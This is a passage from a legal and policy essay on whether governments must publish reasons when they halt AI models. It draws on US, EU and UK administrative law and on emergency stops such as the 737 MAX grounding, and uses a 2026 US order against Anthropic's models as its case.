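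Politicians took this argument seriously when they created the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU that gave an unelected High Authority a new kind of power over parts of the coal and steel industries of six countries. The treaty required the Community to "publish the reasons for its actions", although none of the six had a general duty of this kind at home. Mendes quotes the lawyer Paul Reuter, who wrote in 1953 that under the treaty the common market should be a "glass house". The duty was partly meant to keep people from seeing the High Authority as a club of technocrats. A body that halts AI models is open to the same suspicion because it relies on specialists and private test results, and its orders affect people in other countries who cannot vote against the government behind it.

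*The Quest for Legitimacy in American Administrative Law* (2014) treats transparency more critically, as one of several projects, along with accountability, rationality and public participation, meant to create a "substitute or shadow form of democratic legitimacy" for agencies that lack actual democratic legitimacy.

Shapiro (2005), in *"Deliberative," "Independent" Technocracy v. Democratic Politics*, suggests that demands for reasons can backfire. Shapiro, a law professor at Berkeley, writes that after American judges grew suspicious of expert agencies and began to insist on openness and full justification, government policies became much better tested but also slow and expensive to make. Agencies acquired more expertise, interest groups hired their own experts, and the records became too technical for the judges who had demanded them. The law ended up requiring agencies "to pretend that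 their decisions are fully technically justified".

This could easily happen with AI. A decision to halt a model can involve both a technical question, such as whether the model can write working attack code, and the political question of how much risk a country should accept to keep a useful tool. A department that expects a lawsuit will be tempted to publish test scores as if they settled both questions. Voters would then have more to read but a worse idea of what the government had decided. Many of the experts best able to challenge the scores also work for AI companies, which have their own interests.

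Shapiro accepts that judges' deference to agencies used to leave the government with a monopoly on technical data, and that the new arrangement at least produces competition among experts. The June halt did not produce that competition, because Anthropic published its tests and the government published none.

The delays also depend partly on how much the law demands. Mashaw agrees that American judges' demands for "reasons and yet more reasons" can seriously impede regulation, but he also notes that courts on both sides of the Atlantic ask agencies only to show how they resolved the major issues. A body that halts an AI system could do that in a one-page statement. The pretence is harder to prevent. A law can require the body to state its standard separately from its test results, so that readers can see where it made a judgment about acceptable risk, but it can't make officials candid about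 how they reached that judgment.

### Treating like cases alike

A reason is nearly always broader than the decision it supports. In Schauer's example, a man who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one on other days with the same forecast. Similarly, a body that halts a model because it helps untrained people attack water treatment plants implies that it will halt other models that do the same. Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise. Other people will rely on the reason, so the body should follow it in the next case or explain what is different.

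When a regulator publishes its reasons for a halt, rival developers learn what to avoid, preferably before they release anything. Everyone else can check whether the regulator treats those rivals as it treated the company whose system it halted.

Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, applied this to the June order a day after Anthropic received it. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he complained that the order was secretive and that hardly anyone could have predicted it. He then discussed generality, the legal principle that government should treat like cases alike. Other companies also offered models with advanced hacking abilities. If those abilities were the problem, Frazier wrote, the administration "should be in the process of sending letters to other labs".

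The "if" matters a great deal. Frazier had to take the supposed ground from a post on X by David Sacks. Reporters and officials suggested several others, and each would pick out a different set of companies:

- If the problem was skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, the order should have covered the best models of every leading developer.
- If it was that somebody had got past a very capable model's safeguards, the order should have covered any comparable model with a known jailbreak.
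- If it was Anthropic's alleged refusal to fix a weakness, there may have been no other company to write to.
- If it was that Anthropic had given a company with suspected Chinese ties access to Mythos, the government should have been looking at other developers' customers.

The government was being consistent if it acted on some of these grounds, but singling out one company if it acted on others. Nobody can tell which without knowing what features of the cases the government counted as relevant. So Frazier's complaint about secrecy is better supported than his conclusion about the other labs.

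Schauer is also the best source for the case against requiring reasons. A court that gives a broad reason commits itself in future cases "whose factual detail it cannot now comprehend or accurately anticipate". His example is Shelley v. Kraemer (1948), in which the US Supreme Court stopped courts from enforcing agreements that kept homes from buyers of particular races. The Court reasoned that private discrimination becomes the state's own act whenever state courts enforce it. Applied consistently, this reason would also have covered wills, contracts and complaints about trespassers, and the Court would not go that far in later cases.

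AI changes much faster than property law. A regulator might halt a model in March because it can write working attack code. By December, half the models on the market might be able to do the same, including some that anyone can download. The regulator would then have to either halt them all, which would achieve little, or abandon the reason it gave nine months earlier and look arbitrary.

This is a real drawback, though the regulator can limit it. The commitment that Schauer describes is only presumptive, so the regulator can change course if it has a good explanation, such as "Anyone can now download a model that does this". It could also have written in March that the model "writes attack code that no freely available model can write", which would have held up much better than "writes attack code".

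The drawback of narrow reasons is that they give other developers less guidance. An order based on one model's results in one test in one week gives them almost none. A regulator new to the field should probably accept this at first and give broader reasons as it learns more. It could keep even more flexibility by giving no reasons, but then it would also be free to punish one company and spare another for the same thing.

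### Coercion that citizens can assess

A halt order is a use of political power, since a company that ignores it can expect fines or prosecution. The philosopher John Rawls argues that any use of political power in a democracy needs a special kind of justification, because the power belongs to all citizens together and they will never agree about religion or philosophy. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) says that those who use the power must sincerely believe that their reasons are sufficient, and must also reasonably think that other citizens might reasonably accept those reasons.

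The reasons must be ones that people could be expected to accept as free and equal citizens, not just understand. Rawls gives the example of Michael Servetus, who could understand why the reformer John Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake but could not be expected to accept it as a free and equal citizen. A halt meant to prevent attacks on hospitals would easily pass this test. A halt meant to punish a company for its politics would fail. It would also fail if officials used hospitals as a pretext, because they would not sincerely hold the reason they gave. The test concerns whether officials use their power rightly, which is a separate question from whether an explanation makes people trust them more.

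Rawls's account of public reason is hard to apply to AI halts. He limits it to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, such as religious liberty and the right to vote, and a two-week loss of access to a chatbot is hard to count as either. His test of legitimacy also concerns the reasons that officials would offer "were we to state them", so a department that had excellent reasons but kept them private might pass. Rawls does say that officials should ideally explain themselves to other citizens, but he is again discussing fundamental questions. He is also describing a relationship between fellow citizens, whereas the June order was aimed at foreigners.

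Other philosophers apply the requirement more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* describes the idea as fundamentally about what justifies coercion, and cites Jonathan Quong, who applies the requirement to coercive laws. A companion entry, *Public Reason*, says that rules should be justifiable to everyone they claim authority over, which could include some foreigners.

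Mashaw argues that officials should state their reasons, not merely have them. Unelected officials claim authority because of what they know, a point he takes from the sociologist Max Weber, and their explanations are the only evidence that they used that knowledge. If they do not state their reasons, citizens cannot check either of Rawls's conditions.

The scope objection still seems right to me as a reading of Rawls, if the question is whether every order needs a public defence.

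It has much less force against a demand for published rules. The question of who may switch off a system that hundreds of millions of people use, and on what grounds, is close to a constitutional one, unlike the question of whether Fable 5 should have been offline in June. So Rawls gives critics a better argument against the testing framework that the administration kept secret in August than against the letter of 12 June.

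### Which arguments require publication?

If the aim is to catch errors, the body could record its reasons in a private memo. Publishing them may make officials write more carefully, because they would expect hostile readers, and outsiders can spot mistakes that everyone inside shares. But a few reviewers with security clearance could provide most of this benefit.

Voters cannot check a body's reasons for halting an AI system if those reasons are secret. A judge can still read a sealed file, and legislators can hear the reasons in a classified session, as the four House members offered to do in June. But legislators who have heard secret reasons cannot easily tell their constituents why they are satisfied or alarmed.

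A private letter gives the addressee the reasons that the argument from respect requires, but a government cannot write to hundreds of millions of users, most of whom it could not identify. The European Code of Good Administrative Behaviour, which Mashaw discusses, lets officials give a standard statement when many people are affected and then explain further to anyone who asks. For a hosted model, the obvious standard statement is a web page. It could be short, since most users mainly want to know what the danger was and when the model might come back.

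To treat like cases alike, a regulator must give more detailed reasons to a wider audience. It could privately tell the few leading developers what to avoid, but it would miss start-ups and open-weight developers it has never heard of. Outsiders also need to know the standard and enough of the facts to compare one model with another, or they can't check whether the regulator is favouring some developers.

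Rawls's argument is about what citizens can say to one another, so private reasons cannot satisfy it. It applies more clearly to the rules for halting AI systems than to each order to halt one. Voters, rival developers and Rawls's citizens would all need to see the standard the body applied.

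## What reasons does existing law already require?

American, European and British law all require some officials to explain some of their orders, usually to the company that receives the order and the judge who reviews it. The public mostly gets reasons when a particular statute requires them or when a court makes the decision. The United States has demanding general rules on giving reasons, but Congress exempted the statute that the Commerce Department used in June.

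### The ordinary American rules

Federal agencies normally work under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which governs how they make decisions and how courts review them. Its express requirements for reasons are modest. Under the U.S. Code, an agency that refuses someone's written request must normally give "a brief statement of the grounds for denial". For general regulations, the agency must give a "concise general statement" of their basis and purpose, and a short explanation if it skipped public consultation.

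The APA's rule on licences comes closer to covering a halt order aimed at one company, which is neither a refusal nor a general regulation. Before an agency suspends a licence, it must normally tell the holder in writing what facts might justify the suspension and give the holder a chance to comply. There are exceptions for wilful misconduct and public safety. But AI developers don't generally need a licence to offer a model, so there is usually no licence to suspend.

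The APA also requires courts to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". A judge can hardly tell whether a decision was arbitrary without knowing why the agency made it, and most American law on giving reasons developed in response to this problem.

The oldest of the main rules comes from a dispute over shares. While the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering how to reorganise a utility company, the company's managers bought some of its stock. The SEC refused to let them convert it on the same terms as other shareholders, citing court-developed principles of fairness. In *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp* (1943), the Supreme Court concluded that those principles did not support the order. The SEC might have justified the order from its own experience of such deals, but it had not done so when it decided, so the Court refused to uphold the order on that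 basis. The SEC then refused the managers again, this time with reasons drawn from its own expertise, and the Court upheld the result in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1947).

American courts are stricter about the reasons agencies give than about those given by Congress or lower courts. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, a Yale Law Journal article, points out that courts uphold Acts of Congress on grounds Congress never gave, and that an appeals court can affirm a lower court's correct result despite wrong reasoning. The article argues that distrust of agency lawyers does not fully explain the difference. It also matters that officials use power delegated by Congress, and their stated reasons are evidence that they exercised the judgment Congress wanted from them.

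A reason given at the right time can still be inadequate. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983) concerned a rule requiring new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. The road safety agency scrapped the rule because carmakers planned to fit mostly detachable belts, and it doubted that many people would leave them attached. The Supreme Court unanimously faulted the agency for not considering the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. Five of the nine justices also thought it had dismissed the belts too quickly, since people who don't bother to fasten an ordinary belt might not bother to detach an automatic one.

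Under State Farm, an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. It fails this test if it ignores an important part of the problem, relies on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence. An agency halting an AI deployment would often have to consider a narrower restriction. For example, a department that withdrew a whole model over one jailbreak would have to explain why blocking the affected coding requests was not enough.

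Department of Commerce v. New York (2019) dealt with pretext and involved the same department that later halted Anthropic's models. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted the 2020 census to ask people whether they were citizens, and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Court considered the question itself permissible but rejected a justification that "seems to have been contrived".

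This ruling is narrower than it sounds, because officials may still have unstated motives as long as the reason they give is also genuine. The challengers also had unusually good evidence. Judges normally look only at the file the agency supplies, and they let challengers obtain officials' emails and testimony only after a strong showing of bad faith.

A year later, in Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California (2020), the Court ruled on reasons given after a decision. The government had ended DACA, a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the country as children. The first memo, from September 2017, gave little reason beyond the claim that the programme was unlawful. Nine months later, after a judge had asked for a better explanation, a new Homeland Security Secretary added several policy reasons. The Court disregarded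 them, holding that an agency in this position can explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision with new reasons, but can't defend the old decision with new ones.

Lutnick's letter of 12 June would probably have failed these tests, because it apparently stated no facts. The evaluation that Kessler mentioned to Congress in July would have counted only if it had been part of the decision.

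The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes another gap. The military-intelligence rule covers only a defined set of countries, but Lutnick barred foreign nationals of every country. He also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown thought that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but called the order's worldwide reach unprecedented. Officials may have had a reason for covering every country, for example that a Russian agency could easily borrow a Canadian's account, but under State Farm they would have had to state it.

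### How the export statute removes most of this

Congress has exempted most export decisions from the APA. Under *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, functions exercised under the Export Control Reform Act "shall not be subject to" certain APA sections, including those on the duty to state grounds for a refusal, consultation, protections for licence holders, and court review for arbitrariness. The exemption does not cover the Freedom of Information Act, so a journalist could still have requested the June letter. But that Act only gives people access to existing documents, with exceptions for classified ones, and does not require officials to write an explanation.

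Congress did keep one duty to explain, which is owed to Congress. The President must notify two congressional committees in advance of any proposed amendment to the export regulations and explain its "intent and rationale". A letter to one company does not amend a regulation, so this duty presumably did not apply in June.

Before controlling a technology under the emerging-technology power that Lutnick cited, the government must also identify it through a process involving several departments. The departments must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect American development, and whether controls would slow its spread abroad. According to the U.S. Code, the process must also "include a notice and comment period". This requirement is in the export statute itself, so the exemption from the APA does not remove it.

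The government could have pointed to the department's statutory power to impose interim controls on a technology it has identified, which expressly includes telling a person that they need a licence. It could also have pointed to the department's 2018 public consultation on possible emerging technologies, which included artificial intelligence. But that consultation covered broad fields such as neural networks and took place more than seven years before Fable 5 came out, so it would be a stretch to say it identified two particular models, or the general ability to find software flaws.

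Even if the department did break this rule, a court might not intervene. Without the APA, a challenger has to argue that officials acted beyond their legal powers, which is called an ultra vires claim. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, compared such a claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game. The challenger must show that Congress has not expressly ruled out all court review, that no other route to review exists, and that the agency plainly violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory".

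In 2020 the Commerce Department put Changji, which ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang, on the Entity List because it had concluded that the company used forced labour. The list names foreign parties that generally cannot receive American exports. Changji denied using forced labour and argued that the listing contained none of the "specific and articulable facts" that the department's own regulation called for. The judges doubted that breaking a regulation could support an ultra vires claim, which alleges that an agency exceeded its legal authority. In any case, they saw "no occasion to flyspeck an order's factual findings or explanation", because doing so would largely restore the review that Congress had removed. They cited State Farm as an example of that review.

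A court that followed this decision would not have asked whether Lutnick explained himself properly. It might have asked whether remote use of a model is an export at all, but it would have deferred heavily to the government on that too. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests the department could argue that access to a model eventually gives away the technology through distillation, which means training a new model on a large number of the original model's answers. The essay argues that this is unpersuasive. Export rules already exclude the finished, machine-readable form of software from some controls, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code. But the department would lose an ultra vires case only if its reading of the law were much worse than unpersuasive.

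Part of Chenery, its ban on later justifications, may still apply. Eleven days before the Changji decision, the D.C. Circuit (2022) noted in a case about penalties on FedEx that it had once applied that ban to an ultra vires suit against the Postal Service. If the ban also applies to export controls, the Commerce Department could not defend a letter with a legal theory it first raised in court. Judges would still not examine how well the department had explained its original theory.

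In *Out of Control*, an article about American export rules for foreign-made goods, Teter (2026) writes that ultra vires claims, which allege that an agency exceeded its legal authority, are difficult but more promising than the alternatives. A company could also argue that Congress had handed over too much of its power, or claim compensation for the loss of its property, though compensation would not reverse the halt. Courts can also review civil penalties, so a company could get a hearing and a reasoned decision about its fine, but only if it defied the halt order and risked being fined.

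Constitutional claims also remain. In Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (2014), the President had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, although the statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision itself. Anthropic could have tried the same argument, but it would first have had to show that the order took away a protected property interest, and American courts have long been reluctant to treat exporting as a right. Legion, as a customer, would have had a harder time making that argument.

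A company can also argue that officials punished it for its speech. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California found one of the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic to be "unlawful retaliation". In a separate case the following month, a divided D.C. Circuit panel accepted the Pentagon's national security grounds for excluding Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Neither case was about a halt to public use, but they suggest that whether a claim of pretext succeeds depends heavily on how much judges defer to the government on security.

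The June letter was secret, so the public could not read why Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5. The department does publish its Entity List decisions, usually with a sentence or two about what the foreign party did, although Moloney (2025) complains that they often lack transparency. The public could therefore read, for example, why an American company may not supply a textile mill in Xinjiang.

### The European Union: exact grounds, sent to the company

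Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union places a general duty on the EU's institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts. Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights makes this duty part of a right to good administration, along with the rights to be heard before an adverse decision and to see one's own file.

The Court of Justice expects enough reasoning for the people concerned to understand the decision and for a court to check it, but not an answer to every argument. In Elf Aquitaine v Commission (2011), a cartel case, the Court held that an institution must in principle send its reasons together with the decision, and normally can't add missing reasons once the company has gone to court. This is close to the American rule in Regents, except that European law has no general exemption for trade controls like the one in the American export statute.

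Article 41 binds the EU's own institutions, but national authorities, which do most of the checking of products, must also give reasons. In Heylens (1987), France had refused without explanation to recognise a Belgian football trainer's diploma, and the Court held that he was entitled to know why so that he could decide whether to sue. Under Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation (2019/1020), an authority that restricts a product must state the "exact grounds", send its decision to the company without delay, and tell the company how to challenge it. Except in urgent cases, the company gets at least ten working days to comment before the decision is made.

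The AI Act applies Article 18 to AI. For AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that screens job applicants, the procedure in Article 79 runs roughly as follows:

1. A national authority that suspects a risk evaluates the system. If the system breaks the rules, the authority tells the operator to fix, withdraw or recall it, within 15 working days at most.
2. If the operator does not do enough, the authority itself restricts or bans the system provisionally.
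3. The authority notifies the European Commission and the other member states. It has to describe the alleged breach, the risk, the measures and how long they will last, and it has to include the operator's arguments.
4. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. If somebody objects, the Commission decides the dispute, normally within six months.

Governments across Europe would therefore receive something close to a full statement of reasons, including the company's arguments, but Article 79 does not require the authority to publish it.

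Different rules cover general-purpose models such as Fable 5, which the Commission supervises directly. Under Article 93 it can "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for not complying, so the request is effectively a halt order, unlike the request OpenAI received over GPT-5.6. Article 94 gives the developer the same procedural rights as Article 18. If the Commission had halted Fable 5 in Europe, it would have had to tell Anthropic the exact grounds, but neither article would have required it to tell European users anything.

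There is little practice to draw on because the Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. In November 2025 it proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, mostly to delay deadlines for high-risk systems and give its AI Office a larger supervisory role. It did not seek to change who receives reasons.

Article 80 of the Digital Services Act, the 2022 law on online platforms, requires the Commission to publish its main enforcement decisions, including urgent interim ones, with the names of the parties and the main content of each decision. Europeans therefore have a firmer right to learn why the Commission acted against a social network than why it withdrew an AI model.

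### The United Kingdom: no general duty, but some published notices

British judges have never recognised a general duty to give reasons for official decisions. In Doody (1993), the House of Lords, then the highest court, confirmed this but made an exception. The Home Secretary decided how many years prisoners with mandatory life sentences had to serve before they could be considered for release, and he did not tell them why. The judges held that fairness required him to explain, because a prisoner who doesn't know the reasons can't tell whether they contain a mistake worth challenging.

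Courts have since required reasons in other cases where a lot is at stake for somebody or where a decision looks strange without an explanation, but not for every decision. Soon after Doody, a dental institute challenged a low rating for its research, and the High Court accepted that the funding body did not have to explain the rating because it was a matter of academic judgment. A regulator that halted an AI model might try the same defence, since experts' views on risk also depend partly on judgment. The defence would probably fail if the regulator had relied on test results, which are much easier to report than a general impression of somebody's research.

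The courts have also extended the duty to give reasons beyond the person directly affected. In Dover District Council v CPRE Kent (2017), councillors had approved several hundred homes in a protected landscape against their own officials' advice. The Supreme Court held that the councillors had to explain why. Environmental regulations required it, and the Court thought the common law did too, partly out of fairness to the objectors. The developer had its approval and needed no explanation. The Court's reasoning would apply fairly well to a halt that a regulator ordered against its own testers' advice.

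Parliament requires ministers to publish reasons even for some national security decisions. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block or unwind the purchase of companies and technology. When they make a final order, they must publish a notice that summarises the order, its effect and the reasons for it. They may leave out information that would harm commercial interests or national security.

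One such notice, from November 2022, required the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia to sell most of a factory in Newport, Wales. Ministers said that Nexperia might restart work there on compound semiconductors, a specialised type of chip, in a way that undermined British capabilities, and that the site might give it access to the expertise of neighbouring firms. They published no evidence for either concern, but both were specific enough for the company and outside experts to argue about. Ministers were much vaguer in an earlier notice, which stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They said little more than that the technology might help build defence or technological capabilities that could threaten the UK.

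The Act concerns purchases and licences, so ministers could not use it just to withdraw a chatbot from the public. They must also publish notice only of final orders, not of the interim orders they can make while they investigate. Still, either notice would have been better than the American government's public silence in June, and the Manchester one was only a few sentences long.

### What a court can do about missing reasons

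A company that successfully challenges an agency's reasons may get only a better explanation. American courts usually cancel a decision that an agency has not justified, but they sometimes send it back for better reasons and leave it in force in the meantime. In Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1993), a dispute over fees, the D.C. Circuit said the choice depends on how serious the defect is and how much disruption cancelling the decision would cause.

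In an AI case, the second factor could favour either side. Keeping a hosted model offline harms the businesses that depend on it, but restoring it could let somebody carry out the attack the government feared, which a later court order could not undo. A judge who read a thin but plausible warning about cyberattacks would be tempted to leave the halt in place while officials wrote a proper explanation. If that took six months, the developer might win only after competitors' models had replaced its own.

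Sending a decision back to an agency can still change the result, though the SEC reached the same decision again after Chenery. The government dropped its census citizenship question because the forms had to go to the printer, and after State Farm a new Transportation Secretary brought back a version of the safety rule. Whether an agency tries again seems to depend on deadlines and politics as much as on whether it can find better reasons.

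European judges can annul a decision for inadequate reasons, and will raise the problem themselves if the parties do not. They can also delay the annulment. In Kadi (2008), the Court of Justice annulled a freeze on a Saudi businessman's assets, partly because the EU had never told him why it froze them, but kept the freeze in place for up to three months so the EU could correct the procedure. The EU then gave him a summary of reasons and froze the assets again.

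British courts can order a body to supply reasons or can cancel its decision, as the Supreme Court did in Dover. Since 2022, judges in England and Wales have also been able to suspend a cancellation. They must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same anyway, which weakens the duty to give reasons where the body had good grounds but failed to state them. But they are wary of reasons given after the fact. In Ermakov (1995), the Court of Appeal did not let Westminster council replace the reasons in its letter to a homeless man with different ones from an official's later statement.

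### Who is owed the reasons, and who can enforce the duty

| Law | Reasons for the addressee | Reasons for the public |
|---|---|---|
| US, ordinary agencies | Enough for a court to review the decision | Required for general regulations, but often not for an order to one company |
| US, export controls | None under the APA, and perhaps some under the Constitution | None for a private letter |
| EU, AI Act | The exact grounds | None under Articles 79, 93 or 94 |
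| UK, common law | Where fairness requires them | Occasionally, as in planning cases |
| UK, National Security and Investment Act | At least the published summary | A summary for every final order |

The duties in the right-hand column have little to do with how many people an order affects. A British minister has to publish reasons for blocking one university's licence, while the US Commerce Secretary can withdraw a model from the whole world by private letter. At the other extreme, the Dutch constitution requires judges to give grounds for their judgments and to deliver them in public, so the judge in the Grok case could not simply write privately to the companies. OpenAI's safety committee has no comparable duty under any of these laws because it is part of a private organisation.

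Lawsuits make some reasons public. When an addressee sues, the government usually has to defend its decision in documents that others can read, which is how the public learned where the census question had come from. But the addressee has to be willing to sue. Anthropic did not challenge the June order in court. It was negotiating with the officials who could lift it, and it needed their goodwill for its next model.

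Customers would then have to bring the case themselves. An American company such as Legion can probably show that a halt injured it, but it still has to get past the export statute. In the EU, since the Plaumann case of 1963, anyone challenging a Commission decision that isn't addressed to them has generally had to show that it affects them in a way that sets them apart from everyone else. A subscriber to a chatbot can't do that, and a business that built its product on the model might not be able to either. British courts require only a "sufficient interest" in the matter, so a countryside charity could bring the Dover case even though it owned none of the land.

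## Can the halt come first and the reasons later?

The laws in the previous section mostly assume that officials have time to write out their reasons. An official who believes that criminals are using an AI model to attack hospitals has less time, and may reasonably want to stop the model now and explain later.

### The case for stopping first

If a halt has to wait for written reasons, harm continues while officials write them. Someone who finds a way past a hosted model's safeguards can post the method online within minutes, and anyone who sees the post can use it until the model is halted. Some of the harm is also permanent. If intruders use the model to get into a power company's network tonight, switching the model off tomorrow won't get them out.

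Publishing the reasons before the halt could increase the risk of an attack, since attackers would learn that a weakness exists and that they have only a few hours left to use it.

Fear of a lawsuit may also slow officials down. American courts generally judge a decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time, so a cautious government lawyer will want every possible ground in the document before anyone signs it. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Mashaw and David Harfst argued that defeats in court had pushed the American road safety agency away from writing new rules and towards recalls, which were easier to defend. But a 2012 study of several decades of federal rules, by Jason and Susan Webb Yackee, found little sign that legal requirements had seriously slowed agencies. Both studies concern general regulations, which can take years, so they are a poor guide to an order that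 somebody has to write in an evening.

Early evidence is also thin. At first, a regulator may have only one report from one company's researchers. An honest account of it would look weak, and critics would quote it for months. Officials who expect this may wait for better evidence or overstate their certainty. If the danger is real, halting quickly without an explanation is better than waiting.

### A hearing takes months, but a page takes hours

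These arguments are much stronger against a hearing than against a short written statement, because a regulator that has to wait months for a hearing can't prevent much harm. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspended a weedkiller called DCPA in August 2024. In its order (Federal Register, 2024), the agency assumed that a hearing on permanently cancelling the product would take at least 18 months. It also cited a court's estimate of three or four months for a hearing on whether to suspend the product in the meantime.

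A hearing is slow because the company needs time to read the evidence and find its own experts, and then somebody has to decide between the two sides. Officials can write a short statement from what they already know. If they cannot explain in an hour why they are about to stop a model, they probably haven't finished deciding whether to stop it. A full technical report may well take weeks, but it isn't needed when the halt begins.

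The worry about tipping off attackers doesn't apply to a short statement either, as long as officials wait to release it until the model goes offline. Thin evidence is a more serious problem, but officials can admit that the evidence is thin, as American aviation officials did in 2019.

### Action first, hearing afterwards

The US Constitution forbids the government to take property "without due process of law". This normally means the owner gets some kind of hearing beforehand, but for more than a century American courts have let officials act first in an emergency.

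An early example is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908). City inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a warehouse had gone bad and demanded them for destruction. The company refused, so the city stopped its whole business. The company argued that the city had time to hold a hearing first because the poultry was in cold storage. The Court held that the city did not have to do so, because the owner could sue afterwards and the inspectors would then have to persuade a jury that the food had been unfit to eat. But the Court said that closing the entire warehouse over 47 barrels seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible".

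The government can sometimes act before holding a hearing even when the danger is not physical. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), the government had seized shipments of Nutrilite, a food supplement, eleven times in four months. Nobody claimed that Nutrilite was harmful, but officials objected to its sales booklet, an early version of which credited it with curing or greatly helping everything from hay fever to deafness. The Court held that where only property is at stake, a hearing "at some stage" is enough.

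The trial court had found that the government brought cases across the country to harass the company and damage its business before any of them came to trial. Justice Robert Jackson complained in his dissent that the majority had not dealt with this finding. A developer that suspects officials of halting its model as a punishment would find the ruling discouraging, because it might lose its customers before it could clear its name.

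In Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that requires the government to close a mine immediately if a violation puts the public in imminent danger. Congress had in mind the Buffalo Creek flood of 1972, when a dam made of mine waste collapsed and killed 124 people. A lower court had blocked these closures, partly because officials had wrongly issued three of them against one company. The Supreme Court replied that the company's successful appeals showed the review procedure worked, but added that a pattern of abuse might lead to a different conclusion.

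In all three cases the company knew what officials were objecting to. The inspectors told the warehouse that its poultry was rotten, and the government set out its complaint about the Nutrilite booklet in court. The U.S. Code's *Mineral Lands and Mining* goes further, requiring the inspector to put even an emergency closure in writing, sign it, and describe the violation and the remedy "with reasonable specificity". The order expires after 30 days unless the government holds a public hearing at or near the mine.

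The Supreme Court's general test for how much procedure the Constitution requires comes from Mathews v. Eldridge (1976). George Eldridge complained that the government had stopped his disability benefits without first giving him an oral hearing. The Court weighed:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
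- what the extra safeguard would cost the government, including in delay

Eldridge lost, but before the agency stopped his payments, it had written to him, explained why it thought he had recovered, and invited him to reply.

Under the Mathews test, officials can halt an AI deployment without first holding a hearing, but they have very little excuse for not giving reasons. A hearing beforehand might catch more mistakes than a written statement would, but the delay could be disastrous. A one-page statement delays the halt by an hour or so and lets the developer point out an error the same evening. A court might not apply the test, however. In Hodel, the justices relied on their older emergency cases without working through the Mathews factors.

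### Four emergency stops

American agencies that stop dangerous things in a hurry vary a great deal in how much they explain on the day.

| Stop | Explanation on the day | Time limit | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Legal power, facts, and how much was still unknown | None | Return to service after 20 months, on published conditions |
| Peach Bottom nuclear plant, 1987 | Operators had been sleeping on duty | None | Restart after about two years |
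| DCPA weedkiller, 2024 | About thirteen printed pages of evidence and argument | 90 days, unless EPA moved to cancel the product | The maker gave the product up |
| Canadian Javelin shares, 1975 | One standard sentence | Ten days | 36 more orders, nearly all with the same sentence |

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 with 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 with 157. European regulators suspended the model's flights on the evening of 12 March, according to EASA's *Suspension of Flight Operations* (2019). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded it a day later. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) called that decision a retreat from the agency's earlier assurances that the planes were safe.

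The order, printed as the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), fits on two pages. New information from the wreckage and better satellite tracking had arrived that day. The FAA wrote that these showed "some similarities" between the crashes, enough to investigate "the possibility of a shared cause". It did not claim to know the cause, or that the crashes shared one. Officials can defend a halt on thin evidence this way, by claiming only what they know and explaining why that is enough to act on. The FAA also named its legal powers and told anyone with a substantial interest how to challenge the order in court within 60 days.

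The agency spent the three days after the second crash looking for evidence that linked the two accidents. Once it had that evidence, it wrote the order in less than a day.

The order was much less clear about when the planes might fly again. The FAA would lift it once it was no longer needed to deal with an emergency, which did not tell airlines what Boeing had to fix. A week later the FAA (2019) sent foreign regulators an update on its safety work, but it gave the full conditions only when it ended the grounding. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) required corrective work on the existing American planes, new training for pilots, and maintenance before the aircraft returned to service.

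The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a nuclear plant to shut down immediately. Its rules require it to explain both why it is making the order and why the order cannot wait. The operator can then ask for a quick ruling on the urgency alone, by arguing that the NRC acted on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The full hearing comes later.

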